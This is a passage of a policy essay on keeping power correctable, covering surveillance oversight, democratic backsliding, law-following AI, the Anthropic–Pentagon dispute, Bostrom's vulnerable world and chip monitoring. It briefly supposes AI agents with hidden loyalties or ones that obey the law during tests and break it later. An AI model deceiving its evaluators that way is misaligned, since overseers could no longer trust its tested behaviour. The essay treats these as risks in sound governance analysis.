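The clearest example in surveillance law of a limit that failed is a warrant rule that Congress added to Section 702 in 2018. It required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. According to Goitein, the FBI never complied with it in the six years it was in force. Four questions help distinguish a rule like this from one that works, such as Oregon's ban on political files.

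| Question | FBI warrant rule, 2018–2024 | Oregon's ban in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can say no? | A court, but only if the FBI applies | A judge, once somebody sues |
| Who can see the logs? | Officials and a secret court | Anyone could watch the livestream |
| What happens after a breach? | The programme continued | The judge ordered the recording to stop |
| Would it survive a hostile executive? | The FBI ignored it under two presidents | State courts can enforce it against local police, but it doesn't bind federal agents |

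A court that approves almost every request may not be scrutinising them, or officials may have learned not to submit weak ones. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see how often the judges demanded changes and what the searches produced. Logs can also be symbolic if their entries are vague, as in Flock's number-plate system.

A hostile executive is the hardest test of oversight, because it can remove the overseers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board exists to examine secret counterterrorism programmes from outside the agencies that run them. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. President Trump fired its Democratic members in January 2025 and left one Republican, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) describes.

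In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that two of the firings were illegal. He wrote that the power to make such firings would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). That July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended his order. It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a related dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court has since ruled in that dispute, but James was still urging judges to protect the board in November 2026 (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Even if the fired members win, the board will have lacked a quorum throughout the debate over renewing Section 702.

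### The security case, and where to set the limit

Surveillance does help to prevent attacks, but the figures governments usually quote don't measure how much. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), the US government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. ODNI says the programme contributes 95 per cent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats. Both figures measure how heavily officials use the programme, not what they would have missed without it.

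Better evidence comes from the oversight board, which examined classified cases in 2014, when it still had a quorum. It found about 30 in which the government first learned of an unknown terrorist or plot through Section 702. That year it also examined the mass collection of Americans' phone records and found no case in which they had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended that programme in 2015 and kept Section 702. Two programmes with the same justification can therefore differ greatly in value, and an independent body with access to the files can find out which one works.

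One of the best-known successes was stopping the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The National Security Agency was monitoring an al-Qaeda contact's email address when Najibullah Zazi, then living in Colorado, wrote to it for help with explosives. The case strongly supports watching foreign suspects, but it gives less support to searching the database of collected messages for information about Americans without a warrant, because surveillance of the foreign address turned up Zazi's message.

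*Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. It compares such a search to the FBI getting a tax fraud suspect's returns from the tax authority, and notes that the FISA court has ruled four times that searching the database is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. Defenders of warrantless searches also say agents need to search early, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. In 2025 a federal trial court became the first to require a warrant, in *Hasbajrami*, which was on appeal in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service (2026)). In 2024 a House amendment to require warrants failed in a 212 to 212 tie.

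The tax comparison is weaker than it looks, because federal law makes investigators get a court order to see someone's tax return when investigating most non-tax crimes. Congress has already decided that information the government lawfully holds may need protection from other parts of the government. A warrant rule for Section 702 would protect only Americans and permanent residents, since the proposals don't change the rules for searching for other people's messages.

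Rules that limit how data is used preserve information until somebody needs it. This suits foreign intelligence, because an agency can't know in advance which message will reveal a plot. But such rules depend on the people who hold the data and on everyone who takes over from them. In August 2025 the US tax authority gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 people. One federal judge had earlier let the underlying agreement stand, and by the time another halted the sharing that November, the officials already had the addresses.

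Limits on collection depend less on later restraint. A new government could repeal them and start collecting, but it would begin with an empty database. The drawback is that some information is permanently lost, including information that might have solved a crime. For records of lawful political activity, that loss is usually small and the potential for abuse is high, so Oregon's approach makes sense. Number plate records are a harder case because they often help detectives. A city could delete most of them within minutes but let a judge order the police to preserve those from the streets around a serious crime. Detectives would still lose the records for any crime that wasn't reported in time.

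## Which institutions keep power correctable?

Power stays correctable while people can notice abuses, refuse to take part in them, and replace those in charge. These abilities depend on one another. Voters can't punish a theft they never hear about, and a judge who uncovers it can do little if the police ignore the ruling. Among older institutions, independent courts and competitive elections have the best evidence of keeping power correctable, especially when people use them early. Most equivalents proposed for AI rely on the goodwill of the company or government they are supposed to restrain.

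### Someone to notice

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. Legislators voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Yoon acted openly, but most elected leaders who weaken a democracy do it gradually and under a legal façade, according to a 2025 brief from the expert-rating project V-Dem. Each new law or appointment may look too minor to resist.

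Political scientists call this backsliding. Journalists and civic groups are well placed to point it out, and they are usually its first targets. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming substantially less democratic at the end of 2025. Governments had stepped up censorship in 32 of them and repression of civic groups in 30. These governments evidently regard independent reporting as a threat, but the figures don't measure how often reporting stops them.

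Journalists can't easily see how a company trains its AI models, so some companies have given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, who publish independently but must work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

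Such evaluators might detect a model with a hidden loyalty to the company's executives. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. But the law gives bank examiners access, so a bank can't expel them, while either AI company could let its agreements lapse. The evaluators also can't stop a release. A law could make their access permanent, but a government that had captured the legislature could then choose friendly evaluators or classify their findings.

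### Someone to refuse

V-Dem's brief cites research finding that democracy is less likely to break down where courts are strong. Legislatures can do very little once backsliding has started, often because the leader's own party controls them. In South Korea, by contrast, the opposition held the majority. Countries with strong courts also tend to have longer experience of democracy, so their courts may not be the only reason democracy survives there.

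Term limits often fail to stop presidents who want to stay in office. In 2020 Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of presidents who had reached their term limit since 2000 had tried to stay on, and that most of these attempts succeeded. Public resistance was the usual reason an attempt failed. Courts mostly went along with the president, although Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010.

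El Salvador lost its independent constitutional court before it lost its presidential term limits. President Nayib Bukele's party won a large majority in the legislature in 2021, and on its first day the new legislature dismissed the constitutional judges and the attorney general. That September the replacement judges ruled that Bukele could run again immediately, despite the constitution's ban. In 2022 he introduced a state of emergency to fight criminal gangs, letting the police imprison people without due process. He won a second term in February 2024, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of the country's democratic decline between 2019 and 2021 to that of a military coup.

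Bukele's supporters can say that voters chose this. The official murder rate fell from more than 35 per 100,000 people in 2019 to about 2 in 2024, and his approval rating has exceeded 80 per cent. A term limit would have denied most Salvadorans the president they wanted. But the government has also jailed about 2 per cent of the population under the emergency. If voters change their minds, they will need courts and election officials willing to let Bukele lose.

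Regional and local governments can also refuse. Budapest's opposition mayor hosted the 2025 Pride march as a city event despite Hungary's ban. But the same independence can protect a local autocracy. Southern American states kept most of their Black citizens from voting for decades, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

### Building refusal into machines

If AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, the machines could be designed to refuse. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They define agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The law would give these agents duties but not the full rights of a person. If a minister told one to strike eligible voters off the register, it would refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must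 Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any public power.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make legal compliance last, since an agent might obey the law during tests and break it later. The developer, or anyone else with a copy of the model, could also retrain the agent to remove the restriction, and a legislature could exempt the army from using law-following systems.

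Obeying the law is a weak safeguard once a ruler controls how it is written or interpreted. After September 2021, an agent that followed Salvadoran law as the new judges interpreted it would have had no reason to reject Bukele's candidacy. Law-following AI is therefore better at stopping a leader who breaks the law than one who rewrites it. It could still slow down a leader who rewrites the law, because doing so takes time and usually happens in public.

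Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic reasons that a coup's accomplices could refuse to take part, so an AI that does their work should refuse too. Claude is meant to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair and open, and whether elections, courts and a free press can still hold the powerful to account. Anthropic wrote that Claude's support for such checks need not depend on the law requiring them.

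This deals better with captured law, but it relies on a company's document and a model's judgement to determine who is seizing power illegitimately. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution at any time, and it covers only general-access models, so a specialised model for a government could have different rules. Claude may refuse to help, but it isn't supposed to resist retraining or shutdown. That is sensible while nobody can be sure that a model's values are sound, but it lets whoever controls the training remove the refusal.

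Governments could require several people to agree before a powerful system acts. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs so that no officer can launch alone. This rule doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent.

Cryptography could divide control of an army's AI systems among several institutions. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, a secret key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder receives a different point on the curve. If the curve is a quadratic, any three points are enough to reconstruct it, but two reveal nothing about the key. Suppose that changing the AI systems' instructions required the key, and that parliament, the supreme court, the defence ministry, the military command and an independent inspector each held one point. If a would-be dictator had a 20 per cent chance of controlling each holder,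 and the chances were independent, the chance of controlling at least three would be about 6 per cent.

The chances wouldn't be independent if one party appointed all five holders. A captured legislature could also redistribute the keys. A government could replace the system with one that didn't need them, though doing that across an army would be slow and hard to hide. The arrangement also has a military drawback, because commanders might need to change the instructions during an attack, when the keyholders were hard to reach.

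### When a supplier refuses

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether a company can refuse a government's demands. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, says that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted contracts without such restrictions.

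| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth declares Claude a significant supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its removal within 180 days |
| August | A federal court in California rules against a parallel designation |
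| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The two rulings concern designations under different laws. The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

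Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

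One view is that a private company shouldn't be able to veto the decisions of an elected government. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, supports the Pentagon's position that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders, and Congress can set limits that apply to every supplier. A company that can block surveillance of Americans might also block help for an ally under attack.

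The opposing view is that such refusals are a useful check, especially where the law allows too much. "Any lawful use" could include analysing the location data that agencies buy without a warrant. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Both sides can accept that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. It is harder to settle whether the Pentagon may also make refusal costly in other ways, since the exclusion also stops contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. A company can afford to refuse if it risks losing only one contract, but it may give in if it risks losing many other customers too.

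Anthropic's refusal was a weak check because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Within about a day of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that insists on firm limits alone mostly just loses the business, but if every leading company insisted on them, the Pentagon would have to accept them or build its own models.

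### Someone to replace the people in charge

Once a democracy starts backsliding, it usually breaks down. V-Dem counted 49 cases since 1994 with a known outcome, and democracy broke down in 41 of them. But just over half of the countries that lost their democracy later restored it, a pattern V-Dem calls a U-turn. Most recent recoveries involved some combination of independent courts, honest elections, united oppositions and mass protest. People also acted early, and successful movements halted the decline within about five years on average.

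Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, argue that these recoveries seldom last. Before 1994, about 80 per cent of countries that returned to democracy kept their regained level for five years. Since then, nearly 90 per cent have failed to do so. The only two successes were Mali and Malawi, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth year. The published counts don't quite match the percentages, and five of the 21 recoveries after 1994 were too recent to judge. Excluding those five hardly changes the finding, since it leaves two successes in 16.

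Bianchi and colleagues count a recovery as failed if the country's score falls by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this definition, a recovery can fail even if the country still holds elections that the opposition can win. A democracy that swings between better and worse governments is unstable, but its power is still correctable.

Later events support both sides. Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of how hard it is to rebuild institutions, yet by 2025 V-Dem gave the country its highest rating ever. Zambia, another of their examples, had slipped back into electoral autocracy, meaning it held multiparty elections but fell short of democracy.

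Recoveries can fail because the old government's appointees stay in place. In Poland, Donald Tusk's coalition won power in 2023, but a president and a constitutional court allied with the previous government obstructed its reforms. Poland was still less democratic in 2025 than in 2015. Recoveries can also fail because new leaders often want to keep the excessive powers they inherit.

Hungary's new government has few of Poland's obstacles but faces more of this temptation. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed for 16 years and used a two-thirds majority in parliament to build a system designed to outlast it. V-Dem had classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. The government's tools for political surveillance included Pegasus spyware, which investigators found on Hungarian journalists' phones in 2021, and legal authority to use face recognition at banned Pride events. Fidesz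 still lost decisively in April 2026 to Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) names corruption as a primary reason for the defeat and credits independent media and civic groups with exposing it.

Tisza won its own two-thirds majority with help from electoral rules that favour the largest party. Under those rules, Fidesz had won two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with about 45 per cent of the vote. Magyar's government closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civic groups, and created an agency to recover stolen public assets. By the end of November it had also removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

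Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls these dismissals "perilous but necessary". Poland's experience supports calling them necessary, since holdovers can block reform for years. They are dangerous because the next government with a two-thirds majority could dismiss honest judges the same way.

In its 2025 brief, V-Dem called reversing a democratic decline after ten years "close to impossible". Hungarians have since removed a government after 16 years, but it is too early to say whether their democracy will return to its former level. No country had clearly done that after such a long decline. A good test will be whether Tisza, the new governing party, can lose the election due in 2030 and give up power.

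### Spreading AI more widely

Replacing those in charge is easier if rivals have the means to compete, so some people want to spread control of AI more widely. One way is antitrust law, which can stop a dominant company from shutting out competitors, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and it took until September 2025 for a judge to restrict the company's exclusive distribution deals, including those for its AI app. The judge refused to make Google sell its web browser. A captured government could also enforce antitrust law selectively, prosecuting companies that oppose it and leaving its allies alone.

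Governments can also pay for computing power that companies don't control. Swiss public institutions used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, an open model released in 2025. It was much less capable than the leading commercial models. Such projects give researchers and civic groups an alternative to relying on a few large companies, but the government that funds the computers can cut the budget or decide who may use them.

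Open models are the hardest to withdraw. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't switch it off the way Anthropic switched off two of its models in June 2026. A government could ban the software, but it would have to find every copy to enforce the ban fully.

The main objection is that this spreads dangerous abilities too. Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, and criminals or a secret police force can download it as easily as a newspaper can. Suppose each group with a dangerous ability has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. With five such groups, the chance of at least one misusing it that year is about 0.5 per cent, but with 10,000 groups, misuse by at least one is almost certain.

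Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged against what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. By that test, a model that can check a politician's claims or audit a city's budget adds little danger, while one that gives new help with designing a pathogen adds a great deal. The test is harder to apply when one model can do both.

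## Do measures against other dangers make this one worse?

Some measures against other dangers probably do make this one worse. If anyone could build a weapon that destroyed a city, the surest protection would be to watch everybody, but a government able to do that could also crush any opposition. Whether the protection is worth it depends on how much it changes the risks of catastrophe and tyranny, and on whether people could ever undo the tyranny. The same conflict arises in AI policy, where some proposals would let a government stop companies from training powerful models.

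### If anyone could destroy a city

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates the idea with "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret. Other physicists would have had little reason to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would have spread the knowledge. If the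 government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have tried to work out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, governments might have banned glass after losing a few cities, and enforced the ban with paid informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad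 as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Milder measures would not be enough against easy nukes. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind getting caught, and Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If one person in a million would destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80. Other black balls would need different remedies. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, the danger would come from governments, and surveillance of citizens would do little to reduce it. Bostrom thinks the world would then need an institution strong enough to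 restrain states.

As an example of very effective policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an official watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and software check the officials for abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

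Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build such a surveillance system, and warns that it could protect despots from rebellion. A world government would add a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. Waiting is also risky, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom accepts that such "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be a risk.

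### Comparing the two risks

Let *c* be the amount by which surveillance lowers the probability of catastrophe over a century, and *C* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let *t* be the amount by which surveillance raises the probability of tyranny, and *T* the loss from that tyranny. Leaving aside its everyday costs and benefits, surveillance is worth having only if:

*c* × *C* > *t* × *T*

*T* depends on how long the tyranny lasts. If it ends at a constant hazard rate *h* per year, it lasts 1/*h* years on average, so *T* = *v*/*h*, where *v* is the loss from each year of tyranny. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would be as bad as 100 years of tyranny, and that surveillance makes the catastrophe 2 percentage points less likely but tyranny 1 point more likely. The table measures both sides in years of tyranny.

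| Yearly chance that the tyranny ends | Average length | *c* × *C* | *t* × *T* | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1% | 100 years | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 2 | 2 | Break-even |
| 0.07% | 1,430 years | 2 | 14.3 | No |

A 5 per cent chance of falling from power each year fits the median life of past autocracies, while a 0.07 per cent chance gives a regime even odds of lasting 1,000 years. Two people who agree on how likely surveillance is to prevent a catastrophe or bring about a tyranny could still disagree about whether to build it, because one expects the tyranny to fall as earlier ones did and the other thinks AI could keep it in power.

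Bostrom's threshold includes disasters from which humanity could recover, but the catastrophe could also be extinction, in which case *C* would be enormous too. Extinction and permanent tyranny would both be permanent losses, so their length largely cancels out. The choice then depends on *c*, *t* and how bad life under a permanent tyranny would be compared with no life at all.

Surveillance could even make tyranny less likely, which would make *t* negative. Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned project in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one that frightened governments would start during a crisis. He expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after losing a few cities. This is a good reason to count the tyranny that a catastrophe might cause. But his argument holds only if the people who inherit the calm project are better than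 those who would have built the other one. Heavy policing could also radicalise some people, making an attack more likely.

Nobody has good estimates of either risk. Published guesses about lasting totalitarianism range from below 1 to 5 per cent, and Bostrom gives no probability that a black ball exists. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that nobody had shown a data series in which small groups were becoming more destructive. He also cited the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that unlikely extremes are a poor basis for general rules. The absence of a trend is some evidence against a gradual rise in danger but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since no such series would have shown easy nukes coming.

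### Defence without central control

Measures that lower the risk of catastrophe without adding to the risk of tyranny avoid the need to weigh one risk against the other. *d/acc* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes developing technologies that do this first. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which most buildings filter their air, people carry devices that detect the virus, and anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device warns them and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak dies out without any authority having to track people.

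Buterin objects to the freedom tag because central authorities are often the source of the risk. For example, government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, though this is disputed. A better-established example is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus spreads through the air, the kind of mistake that affects everyone when a central authority makes it.

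Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, and recommends air filters and better monitoring of disease. He and Buterin differ over how far this approach can go. Some weapons may have no affordable defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be among them. By Buterin's own reasoning this is a serious problem, because he expects that where attack is easier than defence, someone may offer protection and then stay in charge permanently.

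AI safety researchers told Buterin that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for most of these defences to be ready. He found this the most compelling criticism and also proposed legal liability and, if that was not enough, a temporary limit on the world's computing power.

### Keeping AI in a few hands

One way to prevent misuse of AI is non-proliferation, which means letting only a few trusted companies or governments have the most dangerous models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), partly because it concentrates power. Their follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear non-proliferation has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments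 could enforce it only because enriched uranium is hard to make.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no such bottleneck, because the methods are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government would have to license releases and restrict open models to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, and it would face the same demands with the next technology. They point out that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way. Courts and later administrations reversed most of those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

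They would rather invest in resilience, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software. Such measures work whoever the attacker is and whichever model they used. The two concede that governments have done little of this. Resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate, whereas a president can restrict one company with a single order.

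Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a trained model is easy to copy, but training one of the best models still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Chips are therefore a physical bottleneck, though they are harder to control than uranium. A delay of a few months could also help if defenders used the time, an argument Narayanan and Kapoor accept for testing models before release.

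### The dispute over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would mostly limit how fast companies can develop AI. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The testing rules could block both releases and training inside a company, but the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

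David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that cover them to suit themselves. He argued that big companies can absorb its fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion and half at one earning $100 million. But if the law covered only companies near the frontier, most makers of small models would pay nothing. A challenger would start paying just as it became a serious competitor, so the effect on competition would depend heavily on how the law defined "near".

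In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also slowed its own work, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period. Anthropic describes these steps as experiments, so it can abandon them.

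The government could also misuse the power to block training. An official could threaten to use it against a company that refused to help with surveillance, and the Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) says that the government should be able to block dangerous models but must not have "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Buterin warns that safety laws usually exempt the government's own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. A law that slowed every company but not the army would concentrate power even if its regulators were honest.

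However, the waiting period might help to spread power by slowing the AI self-improvement that MacAskill thinks could make one group dominant. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar legal requirement would give rivals time to catch up. Parekh cites Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, rivals could close much of the gap in 90 days.

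*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. Europe's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability gives no official the power to stop a company, so it adds very little to the risk of tyranny. But a company can't pay more than it has, so one worth $100 billion that risked causing $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, a position that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval.

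Supporters of Amodei's plan need to show that tests can reliably identify dangerous training and that the law would keep officials from using their power to reward friends and punish critics, but these aims conflict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a milder proposal, in which a federal agency must test each frontier model before release but can't block the release, and the developer may release the model if the agency misses a deadline. An agency this weak would be hard to abuse, but if it were short of staff it would also prevent very little.

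Sacks needs to show that the danger is small or that liability would reduce it about as much as regulation would. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". That is an opinion about the size of *c*, and it needs evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that defences will be ready before the abilities they are meant to counter, and their own account of government inaction makes that doubtful.

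### Watching chips instead of people

Monitoring machines rather than the public might lower the risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI developers, and their large data centres are hard to hide. Inspecting those data centres would involve far fewer people than fitting eight billion with freedom tags. Inspections would only help against dangers that require a great deal of computing power, so they would not stop people from using a dangerous model they had already downloaded.

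Buterin proposes a system that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one company and spare its rival, which removes much of the danger of political favouritism. But any one of the bodies could stop all the chips by not signing. If each had a 2 per cent chance per year of failing to sign for a bad reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 6 per cent a year.

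This system hasn't been built, so nobody knows whether engineers could bypass the lock. The lock would also become less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, then in about two years someone could match today's best model with a tenth of the computing power. Congress has considered a more modest measure, a chip security bill that Mowshowitz lists among those Amodei supports. The version introduced in 2025 would require location verification for certain exported chips. That could expose smuggling but would not reveal what the chips were computing.

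The best evidence on monitoring facilities comes from nuclear inspections, and it is mixed. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. But before the 1991 Gulf War they had regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and missed a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspection works much better at sites inspectors know about. In biology, Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone, which would help only until the equipment became cheap and easy to use.

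Verification can also be designed so that an inspector learns only the answer to one question. Bostrom describes a system that operates only if several independent parties consent, and that shows officials only the information they need. Cryptographers can already answer simple questions this way, such as which phone numbers appear on both of two lists. It would be harder to prove that a data centre was not training a forbidden model while keeping its customers' work private. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to such designs but leaves open how likely they are to succeed.

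Governments have more experience with expiry dates. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law kept versions of several emergency powers until the end of 2020. Parliament then extended that deadline, and in 2021 it made the powers permanent. The deadlines forced repeated debates, but they didn't restore the earlier limits. In Buterin's scheme, the chips need new permission to run every week, but the power to stop them has no expiry date. Engineers could design the locks to open permanently after ten years, but data centres replace their chips more often than that, so a government that wanted to keep the power could require locks on the new chips.
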